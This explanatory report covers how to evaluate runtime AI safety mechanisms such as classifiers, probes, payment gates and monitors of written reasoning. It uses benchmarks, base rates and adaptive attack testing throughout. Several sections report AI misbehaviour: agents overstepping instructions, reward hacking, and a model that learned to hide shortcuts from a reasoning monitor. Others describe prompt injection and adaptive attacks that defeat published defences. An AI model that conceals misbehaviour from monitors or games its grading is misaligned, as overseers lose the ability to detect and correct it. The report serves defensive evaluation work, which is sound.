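# Evidence standards for runtime safety mechanisms in AI systems: demonstrations, benchmarks and adversarial testing

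## What runtime safety mechanisms do and what it means to trust one

A runtime safety mechanism checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal signals or actions during use and can block, stop or restrict what the system does. Examples include filters on incoming text, classifiers that screen a model's answer as it appears, spending limits and emergency stops. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but clever rephrasing can defeat that training, so they put separate checks around the model. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes this practice.

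Trusting a runtime safety mechanism means letting an AI system do things that its owner would otherwise forbid or check by hand. Many people now do this when they use Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. Since August 2026, a classifier has by default reviewed the actions that Claude Code users on most plans used to approve one at a time (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

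In a simpler, invented example, an office assistant reads a firm's mail, drafts replies, files documents and can make payments. A safety classifier, which is a model trained to label actions as acceptable or harmful, must approve each action before it takes effect. This classifier is called the gate below. The assistant proposes 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster or a contract sent to the wrong client. It proposes an action every 2.6 seconds on average, but at peak it sends the gate 10 checks a second. Each check takes 50 milliseconds, so a gate that handles one check at a time is busy for half of every peak second.

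### Where a mechanism can sit

Suppose a message arrives with an invoice and a request to pay it. The earliest possible check happens before the text reaches the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code. A detector scans files, web pages and other retrieved material for planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the material.

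While the model processes the invoice, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers of its computation. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in its public Gemini models. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. But they are fragile, and those trained on short texts did poorly on long ones until the team changed their design.

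A safety mechanism can also check the model's answer, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for Anthropic that first judges the user's prompt, then judges the reply in small batches as the model generates it, always together with the prompt. Including the prompt matters because a reply that looks harmless alone may not look harmless alongside the question that produced it.

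When an assistant can pay invoices, its actions matter more than its text. Tool-action approval places a gate between the model's proposed action and its execution. Checking at this point is particularly useful for payments because, as *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) points out, some harms become irreversible once the action executes.

Permission limits work differently because they don't judge individual cases. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists spending caps, separate permissions for each tool and credentials that give access only to what a task requires. A $500 spending cap blocks a $600 payment whether the invoice is genuine or a convincing fake.

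The last resort is to stop the agent. Claude Code's auto mode does this after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session, then hands control to the user. If no user is present, the software ends the process.

Wherever a control sits, it can check only the actions that pass through that point. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) therefore sorts an agent's actions into those that a control checked, those that bypassed it and those that something else prevented. If the office assistant can also start a payment through a route that skips the gate, even a perfect classifier at the gate cannot check that payment.

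### Three parts that fail separately

Engineers in the process industries have long divided protective equipment into three parts. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the standard IEC 61511, which names them as sensors, logic solvers and final elements. In a chemical plant, these might be a pressure gauge, a controller and a valve. The same division fits safety mechanisms in AI systems, with a decision rule as the logic solver and a means of intervening as the final element.

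| Mechanism | Sensor | Decision rule | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Text of the incoming mail | Score for planted instructions exceeds a threshold | Drop the mail or attach a warning |
| Reading of activations | Numbers inside the model | Probe score exceeds a threshold | Halt the answer or call a slower check |
| Output check | Draft answer, batch by batch | Classifier score exceeds a threshold | Cut the answer off |
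| Approval of tool actions | Proposed payment and the user's instructions | Classifier's verdict | Refuse the payment |
| Permission limit | Amount and payee | Fixed cap or list | Reject the order |
| Shutdown | Count of recent refusals | Count reaches its limit | End the session |

A sensor fails when the information needed for a correct verdict never reaches the decision rule. Designers sometimes accept this deliberately. Anthropic's action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Its designers removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationalisation could not sway the verdict, and they removed retrieved material because it can contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. A gate built the same way for the office assistant could not compare the account number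 on a payment with the one on the invoice.

The decision rule can fail even when the sensor works. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the dangerous operation, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A human reviewer can fail in the same way. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command on the screen. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. When the request came after fifty or more others, the testers stopped the command only about 5% of the time.

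The remaining part of a runtime safety mechanism is the intervention. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and that its value depends on whether the signal triggers a suitable response in time. An alarm that reaches an accountant on Monday cannot stop a payment that cleared on Friday. A warning attached to a suspicious email is also a weak intervention, because it works only if the assistant heeds it.

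### Misses, false alarms and attack success

Most decision rules compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the mechanism lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks.

Anthropic's figures for the first version of auto mode show what the two rates mean at scale. The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. If the office gate did exactly as well, a month would look like this:

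| | Gate blocks | Gate approves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 83 caught | 17 missed |
| 999,900 harmless actions | about 4,000 false alarms | about 995,900 rightly approved |

Each rate is calculated within its own row, so neither depends on how common harm is, but other quantities do. Of roughly 4,080 blocked actions, only 83 are harmful, about one in fifty, so a clerk who reviews the alarms will spend nearly all their time on false ones. Overall accuracy is close to useless here because the gate is right in 99.6% of cases, while a gate that approved everything would be right in 99.99%.

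Used alone, the fast first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In the office, that would mean 7 misses a month instead of 17, but about 85,000 false alarms. Whether the first stage alone is better than the full classifier depends on what a wrongful payment costs, what people do when the assistant keeps refusing them, and what the gate replaces. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who had carefully reviewed every action.

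A classifier's miss rate also depends on the cases it is tested on. The same version that missed 17% of real overstepping actions missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In tests that involve attacks, testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of the attacker's goals, that succeed under stated rules. This rate describes the whole system. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of defences against attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, that an attack must defeat both the model's own refusal and the guardrail around it. They measure separately how often attacks pass the guardrail. If the office assistant ignored nine out of ten planted instructions and the gate missed 20% of the harmful payments that followed, 2% of attacks would succeed. That low rate would hide the gate's weakness, and more attacks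 would succeed if a new model obeyed more planted instructions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often do not support the comparisons people draw from them. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but the comparison is worthless. They hold that an attack success rate is meaningful only if evaluators specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack, including the resources and information available. Evaluators must also specify how they combine individual attempts, because the same hundred attempts can be reported as a 1% success rate or as one successful attack.

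Most of this belongs in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and budget they have. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by access. An external attacker cannot instruct the agent directly but can plant material that it will later retrieve. For the office assistant, this is any stranger who has its email address. A user-level attacker, such as a dishonest employee, can give the agent instructions. An internal attacker can alter components such as the model or its memory. The gate may work well against strangers but give no protection against someone who can edit its threshold.

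### Errors that arrive and errors that someone looks for

The cause of harmful actions determines what a measured rate can predict. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and exceeds what the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, planted instructions have hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. At the time of writing, the company had not seen the fourth in practice.

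An AI assistant takes overeager actions and makes honest mistakes at some natural rate, and nobody selects these actions for their ability to get past the gate. If the gate missed 17 of 100 such actions this month, and neither the assistant nor its work changes, it will probably miss about 17 in 100 next month. More traffic brings proportionally more misses, so the firm can plan for them.

It is harder to predict how a safety mechanism will perform when an opponent is trying to defeat it. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham described this problem for cryptographic protocols, which computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham attribute this to the hostile opponent, who causes the wrong answer when it does the most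 damage.

In the office, a fraudster whose first invoice fails can send a second with different wording. Once a version gets through, the fraudster can send it again, and the gate's miss rate for that message is close to 100%, whatever it was on average. The fraudster also chooses the number of harmful actions, so it is no longer fixed at 100. An attack revised in response to the defence is called an adaptive attack.

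The same caution applies to rates measured on deliberately difficult cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks designed to find where auto mode's classifier fails. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic rightly warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, which consists mostly of other kinds of cases. An attacker who keeps trying may still succeed more than 7% of the time.

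### Turning "the gate is safe" into something testable

If the firm's software supplier says only that the gate is safe, no record of events could disprove the claim. If 17 harmful actions went through last month, the supplier can reply that no filter is perfect. If a fraudster got paid, it can say the gate was only meant to catch the assistant's own mistakes, and if a verdict came too late, it can say the verdict was correct. The claim becomes testable once the supplier specifies a harm, an attacker, a tolerated failure rate and a deadline for verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise starts from a stated requirement, with the threat actors and assumptions written down.

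For the office assistant, the supplier's sentence could become three claims:

1. On bypass: of the harmful payments that the assistant proposes by its own mistake, the gate approves at most 5%. Of outsiders who can do nothing except send the firm mail, up to 1,000 messages each within a month, at most 1 in 100 obtains even a single payment to an account of their choosing.
2. On failure: when the classifier crashes, loses its connection or returns an unreadable answer, a payment executes without a valid approval in at most 1 in 1,000 such faults, and a person on duty receives an alarm within a minute. (In engineers' terms the gate fails closed, where one that waved payments through would fail open.)
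3. On delay: at 10 checks a second, 999 out of 1,000 verdicts arrive within 200 milliseconds, and an order to stop halts all pending payments within two seconds. Both limits also hold while an outsider floods the mailbox.

The numbers are illustrative, and a firm that moves larger sums would set stricter ones. A good result on one claim is weak evidence for the others. For example, a classifier with a very low miss rate may be part of software that approves every payment after a timeout. A gate that never crashes may still have a weakness that any patient fraudster will find.

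The claims also differ in how hard they are to check. If the gate approves 17 out of 100 mistaken payments, the 5% limit is plainly wrong. The limit on outsiders is much harder to establish, because each trial is a campaign of up to 1,000 messages by someone trying to defeat the gate, and a single campaign cannot confirm or refute a claim about 1 in 100.

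## What demonstrations and benchmark scores can and cannot show

A firm that asks its supplier for evidence is more likely to see a demonstration than the results of hundreds of attack campaigns, which suppliers rarely provide. A demonstration is a run on chosen cases that shows the gate working at least once. For example, the supplier might send the assistant three fraudulent invoices while the firm's managers watch the gate refuse all three payments. The supplier may also quote a benchmark score, such as the share of harmful requests in a published test set that the classifier caught. Both are evidence, but they support narrower claims than the ones the firm wants to rely on.

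### What a successful run proves

The three refusals prove that the gate can block those three payments. They don't show that it meets the firm's limit on bypass, because that limit applies to every harmful payment the assistant will propose by mistake, rather than to payments chosen for a demonstration.

A gate that misses half of all harmful payments would still have a one in eight chance of blocking all three cases if the managers drew them at random from past frauds. But the supplier picked the cases and probably rehearsed them, so even this poor gate would pass every time. A good gate would too, so the managers have learned almost nothing about which of the two they are buying.

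A demonstration is stronger evidence when it shows a mechanism failing than when it shows it working. A single fraudulent payment that gets through a payment gate disproves the claim that the gate stops all fraud, but not the claim that it misses at most 5% of fraudulent payments, since a gate can meet that limit and still let some through.

A few successful runs can be enough to show that a safety mechanism is feasible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded instead of doing the task. This showed that a weaker model can supervise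 a stronger one in this way, whatever the miss rate might be on other tasks.

Demonstrations are also good at exposing faults in how the parts fit together. When the fraudulent invoice arrives, the gate has to receive the proposed payment, assess it and stop the order before it reaches the bank. If the payment software sends payments that the gate has rejected, one run with a test account will reveal the fault. A benchmark that feeds text to the classifier alone can't reveal it, however many cases it contains. The run takes an afternoon, so it makes sense to do it first.

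If the managers ask for the exact software version, settings and inputs, their own staff can repeat the demonstration. A classifier built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same input because such models usually generate words partly at random. Sending the same three invoices twenty times would show whether the refusals are consistent.

### What a fixed test set adds

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test cases written without reference to how the tested mechanism responds. Benchmarks are useful for choosing between products because every product faces the same cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available safety classifiers, or guardrail models, on 1,445 requests, of which a guardrail should have blocked 935 and allowed 510. Most of the requests came from published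 collections, including the benchmark JailbreakBench, attacks that people had posted online and ordinary conversations. Each model judged each request once. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% correctly, and the worst model classified 38.0% correctly.

Using the same cases also makes small differences easier to interpret. Suppose the supplier updates the office gate and runs the old and new versions on 1,000 stored examples of harmful payments. The old version misses 50 and the new one 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cases where the two versions disagree. McNemar's test, which Young used, compares *b*, the number of cases that only the first version gets wrong, with *c*, the number that only the second gets wrong:

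χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the new version catches 30 payments that the old one missed but misses 20 that the old one caught, χ² is 100/50, or 2. That is below 3.84, the usual threshold for ruling out chance at the 5% level, so the improvement may be due to chance. If the new version instead catches 12 that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one caught, the net gain is still ten payments, but χ² is 100/14, or about 7.1, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

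Engineers can also use the same stored cases for regression testing, which means checking that an update has not broken something that used to work. In the first version of the example, an engineer can open the 20 payments that the update newly lets through and look for what they have in common. It doesn't matter much here whether the test set resembles real traffic, as long as it stays the same.

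Ten models make 45 pairs, and some will differ by chance. Young therefore used a significance threshold of about 0.1% for each pair instead of 5%. Qwen3Guard's lead over each of the other nine models met it. But such a test rules out chance only for requests like those in the set, and the results here depended heavily on the set.

### Who chose the cases

Young found average error rates across all ten models of between 8.9% and 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, where most harmful requests are blunt. The error rate was 96.8% on requests Young wrote to look like ordinary corporate business. Someone building a test set can therefore raise or lower the error rate by changing the mix of blunt and disguised requests, even if the models stay the same. If the models err on 20% of blunt requests and 97% of disguised ones, a set with one disguised request in ten gives an error rate of about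 28%, and a set with equal numbers gives about 58%.

Hard cases can also mislead. The corporate category contained only 28 requests, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. The labels are also open to dispute, because some of the borderline examples are questions that a locksmith's apprentice or a toxicology student might innocently ask. The people who labelled the new requests agreed almost perfectly, but that shows only that they shared a standard, and a firm that employs locksmiths might want a different one.

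Choosing which models to compare against, like choosing which cases to show, can give too favourable an impression even when every number is correct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, with earlier ones. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report, the blogger thezvi complains that it sometimes uses Gemini 3.8 Flash for comparison and sometimes Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always wins.

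Sometimes the tests leave out an important property. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors that reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be very good at this, better than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

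### Test cases that the classifier has seen before

Published test sets can also end up in training data, because developers collect that data from the internet. A classifier may therefore have learned the test cases along with the correct answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A high score on a contaminated test set no longer shows that the classifier can handle cases it hasn't seen.

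Young looked for signs of it by comparing scores on the 1,300 requests from published sources with scores on the 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's score fell by 57.2 percentage points, from 91.0% to 33.8%, while the score of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. The table shows the five models that did best on the new requests and the share of harmless requests each wrongly blocked.

| Model | Score on published requests | Score on new requests | Gap in points | False alarm rate |
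|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 34.3% |

The fall is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error with 145 requests is about 8 points either way. The roughly 500 harmless conversations among the published requests, which most models handled easily, do not explain it either. Young's totals imply that, among harmful requests alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the published ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

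A small gap doesn't make a classifier good, although a large one is a good reason to distrust the published score. Young concludes that generalisation should be the main measure of a guardrail, and suggests the two models with the smallest gaps for settings where new attacks are likely. The table casts doubt on this advice. A classifier that guessed at random would score 50% on both sets and have no gap, and the two recommended models are not far from that. Both block more than a third of harmless requests. At Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's rate, the office gate would wrongly stop about 343,000 actions a month. The model also sometimes wrote harmful content itself instead of giving a verdict. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B got only four fewer of the 145 new requests right, with about a third of the false alarms.

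The scores on the new requests also need careful interpretation, because 135 of the 145 requests were harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 93.1% on them, far above every model in the study.

Contamination is only one possible cause of the gap. Young notes that the models may instead have learned the style of the published attacks, or that the new requests may be harder. A better experiment would add fresh requests that match the published ones in style and difficulty. If scores stayed high on those, memorised test cases could not be the main cause. For the firm, the published score is a poor guide to performance on different kinds of requests, whatever the cause of the gap.

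*On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 guardrail models with altered inputs and with attacks designed to get around safety training. Simple alterations, such as spelling changes, evaded most of the models. Adding a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes, got past them 44.5% of the time on average. A classifier that depends heavily on wording can therefore score well on a benchmark that words each harmful request only one way. The average also doesn't show how the 15 models differ, so a firm that has chosen one needs the figure for that model.

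### Tuning to the test

Even a fresh test set loses its value if the supplier keeps adjusting the gate until the result looks good. Suppose the supplier tests twenty versions of the gate, each on 100 harmful payments, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version misses five payments or fewer. The supplier can then truthfully report a test result of 5%, but the gate will still miss about 10% of harmful payments when the firm uses it.

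Thresholds are the easiest thing to adjust in this way. One classifier's errors at twenty different thresholds are correlated, so luck plays a smaller part. But the supplier can still pick the threshold that happens to separate the harmful from the harmless cases in this set, and that threshold may work less well on the firm's own payments.

A guardrail model's score also depends on the template around each request, which tells the model what to judge and how to answer. Young tried seven templates with five of the models. Qwen3Guard's overall score varied by only one percentage point, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A supplier could raise ShieldGemma-2B's reported score by about 20 percentage points just by choosing the template, and a firm whose software used a different one would not get that improvement.

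The usual remedy is to choose the threshold and template on one set of cases, then leave them unchanged and test once on cases that the people tuning them have not seen. If they adjust the gate after seeing the result, they need another unseen set.

### False alarms and the base rate

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a filter that blocks everything detects all harm. Even when a supplier reports both, the filter can look much better in a test than in an office where harm is rare.

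Suppose the supplier offers a gate that detects 95% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each month it catches 95 of the office's 100 harmful actions and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The clerk who reviews the alerts therefore receives about 1,100 a month, and more than nine in ten of them are false.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

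share of alerts that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For the office, *p* is 0.0001, and the result is about 8.7%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, *p* is 0.5, and the result for the same gate is 99.9%. The results differ because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one in the office, so even a tiny error rate on them produces most of the alerts.

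The formula also shows that the clerk would benefit more from fewer false alarms than from better detection. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds five real alerts, and the share of alerts that are real rises only to about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% raises that share to almost half. The five extra frauds may still be worth catching, because the firm's losses from them may matter more than the clerk's time.

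The gate can still be useful when only a low share of its alerts are real. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the clerk spends about 37 hours a month on them and can stop up to 95 harmful actions, which may be worth the time. But the clerk may start approving actions out of habit, as Anthropic's human testers apparently did.

A false alarm rate this low is also hard to measure. Young's 510 harmless requests would be far too few, because a gate with a rate of 0.1% would flag none of them about 60% of the time, and a gate with a rate of 0.01% would flag none about 95% of the time. Zero alerts would therefore not show which of the two rates a gate has. Harmless cases are easy to get, though. The firm can run the gate on several months of its own past payments and count the alerts.

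### Cost and delay

Benchmark scores usually leave out how long a classifier takes to reach each verdict. Young measured accuracy, false positives and false negatives, but not speed. If a gate has to approve every action before it takes effect, a firm cannot use a classifier that is too slow, however accurate it is.

Suppose a more accurate classifier needs 120 milliseconds per check, and the present one needs 50. At the peak rate of 10 checks a second, each second would bring 1.2 seconds of work, and the queue would grow for as long as the peak lasted. After ten minutes, 1,000 actions would be waiting, and a new one would wait two minutes to be checked. The new classifier would score higher on the supplier's benchmark, but the gate would exceed its limit of 200 milliseconds.

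The firm could buy more hardware, or send only some of the actions to the new classifier. The second option lowers the overall detection rate. If the new classifier catches 98% of the harmful actions it checks, but the firm has capacity to check only 80% of actions, chosen at random, the gate catches about 78% of all harmful actions. The old classifier would do better if it checked every action and caught 80% of the harmful ones.

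### When an indicator improves because the monitor sees less

If a gate's alerts fall from one month to the next, the assistant has not necessarily become safer, as an accident at Google shows.

Google, like OpenAI, monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Training reinforces either behaviour because both lower the penalty.

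Cheng quotes Google's measurements of how the model's behavior changed over training. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough estimate of what a monitor of the reasoning would have detected starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them.

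| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The total number of shortcuts rose by a quarter, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. Yet a monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have reported a fall of about 10%, and a count of suspicious words would have fallen by 61%. Both results would have been mistaken for progress. The number of alerts equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share the monitor can detect, so a fall in alerts alone cannot show whether there were fewer harmful events or the monitor detected a smaller share of them.

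Google could tell the difference because it could check the solutions themselves and had a comparable training run in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. But this was one small run that did not feed into any production model. Like a demonstration, it shows that the effect can occur, and it gives no reliable estimate of how often or how strongly it occurs elsewhere.

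Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that pressure on written reasoning could teach models to conceal their intentions. Google's stated policy, which thezvi quotes, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Some pressure may remain because Google uses what the monitors find to fix flaws in its training tasks. Thezvi suspects that some kind of indirect pressure may be one reason written reasoning is getting harder to monitor.

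OpenAI faces the same difficulty as Google. It acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, in a statement that appears in *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the trend continues in later models, the company expects to lose much of its confidence that current monitoring can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

The office gate could also miss harmful payments for a more ordinary reason. Suppose it blocked 83 harmful payments last month and only 40 this month. The assistant may have made fewer mistakes, or an update may have changed the format of its payment orders so that the gate no longer recognises some of them. Auditing a random sample of approved actions is unlikely to show which, because harmful actions are so rare. If the gate let 60 through among nearly a million approvals, an audit of 1,000 would have only about a 6% chance of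 finding at least one.

The firm would learn more by planting known cases, such as 100 fraudulent test payments in the month's traffic. If the gate catches as many of these as before, the drop in alerts probably reflects a real drop in fraud, at least of that type. The planted cases must look like ordinary work to both the gate and the assistant. This is becoming harder to achieve. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon recognises that it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and the evidence on how far this changes its behaviour is mixed.

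## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence

The 100 planted payments show whether the office gate still catches frauds the firm already knows about. In an adaptive test, the supplier finishes the gate first, and testers then search for inputs that get past it, as a real fraudster would.

The order matters because it changes what the test measures. If a fraudulent request can take 1,000 wordings and the gate blocks 990 of them, a benchmark that draws wordings at random will give a miss rate of about 1%. A fraudster who tries one wording after another will find one that gets through after about 91 messages on average, and can then reuse it.

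Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. A static benchmark measures *s*(*a*₀, *D*) for a fixed attack *a*₀. An adaptive test is meant to estimate the maximum of *s*(*a*, *D*) over all attacks that the threat model allows. If *a*₀ is one of these attacks, the maximum can't be lower than the benchmark figure, because an attacker can still use *a*₀.

Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while someone who searches for it deliberately may be much more likely to find it.

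### The history of the idea, 1883 to 2020

The assumption that attackers know the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to machine learning. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

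Sometimes the defence's design is public. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) examines a guardrail whose vendor, TypeSafe, publishes the questions it recommends putting to the classifier, so an attacker can read them.

Image recognition researchers learned the same lesson between 2017 and 2020 while trying to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the detection methods they studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

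A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Seven worked by hiding information that the usual attack algorithms rely on. This stopped the algorithms, but images that fooled the classifiers still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible" and reported that the classifier was 32.8% accurate under attack. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

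The share of designers who tested their own defences adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But the team circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences it chose, although almost all of them had an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

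A few defences held up, including adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks generated against it during training. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, one such classifier got 47% of images right under attack, in line with its designers' claims. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. No defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and robustness in practice.

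### An adaptive test, step by step

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist and warned readers not to follow it mechanically. The firm can use the checklist's main points, with some later additions, to test its claim that at most 1 in 100 outsiders can obtain a payment by sending it mail.

1. Fix the claim and the gate. The supplier freezes the model version, the threshold and the permissions, and the firm writes down which attacker it has in mind. If a tester gets a payment through by bribing the accountant, the firm has learned something useful, but the claim about people who only send mail still stands.

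2. Disclose the design to the testers. They should get the code, the classifier's instructions and, if possible, a copy of the gate to experiment on. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as they spent on the security evaluation, and a firm that withholds its code will pay for similar work.

3. Set the access and the budget. Testers can know how the gate works and still, in the final run, have no way to reach it except the firm's email address. The claim limits them to 1,000 messages. The firm should not also limit their computing power, because it has no control over how much a real attacker uses. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence is no more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

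4. Check that the attack beats an undefended system. The testers first attack the assistant with the gate switched off. If no fraudulent payment goes through then either, a later failure against the gate is no evidence that the gate works. The gate must also receive the same information in the test as it will in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence that had a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled an internal slot. A stronger attack would not have exposed this error.

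5. Let the testers revise. After each failure they study the response, work out why the gate blocked the payment and try something else. Their methods should differ substantially, since ten variants of one idea are worth little more than one.

6. Report the results against effort. The firm needs to know what share of campaigns had succeeded after 10, 100 and 1,000 messages. If success is still rising at the end, a more patient attacker would do better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports also give the model version, the delay that the defence adds, the number of harmless requests it refuses and the evidence that whoever judged the attacks did so correctly.

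7. Repeat the test after each repair. If the supplier blocks the messages that worked, sending them again confirms only that the patch is in place. The testers need to know what changed and attack the new version afresh.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against attacks adapted to each defence. Some were meant to stop users from bypassing a model's safety training, and others to stop prompt injection. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

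The team chose an attack for each of the twelve defences and tuned it to that defence's design, with no tight limit on computing power. Most of the attacks were automated, but the team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences by hand. The adaptive attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

| Approach | Defence | Success under adaptive attack |
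|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
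| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with the design known |

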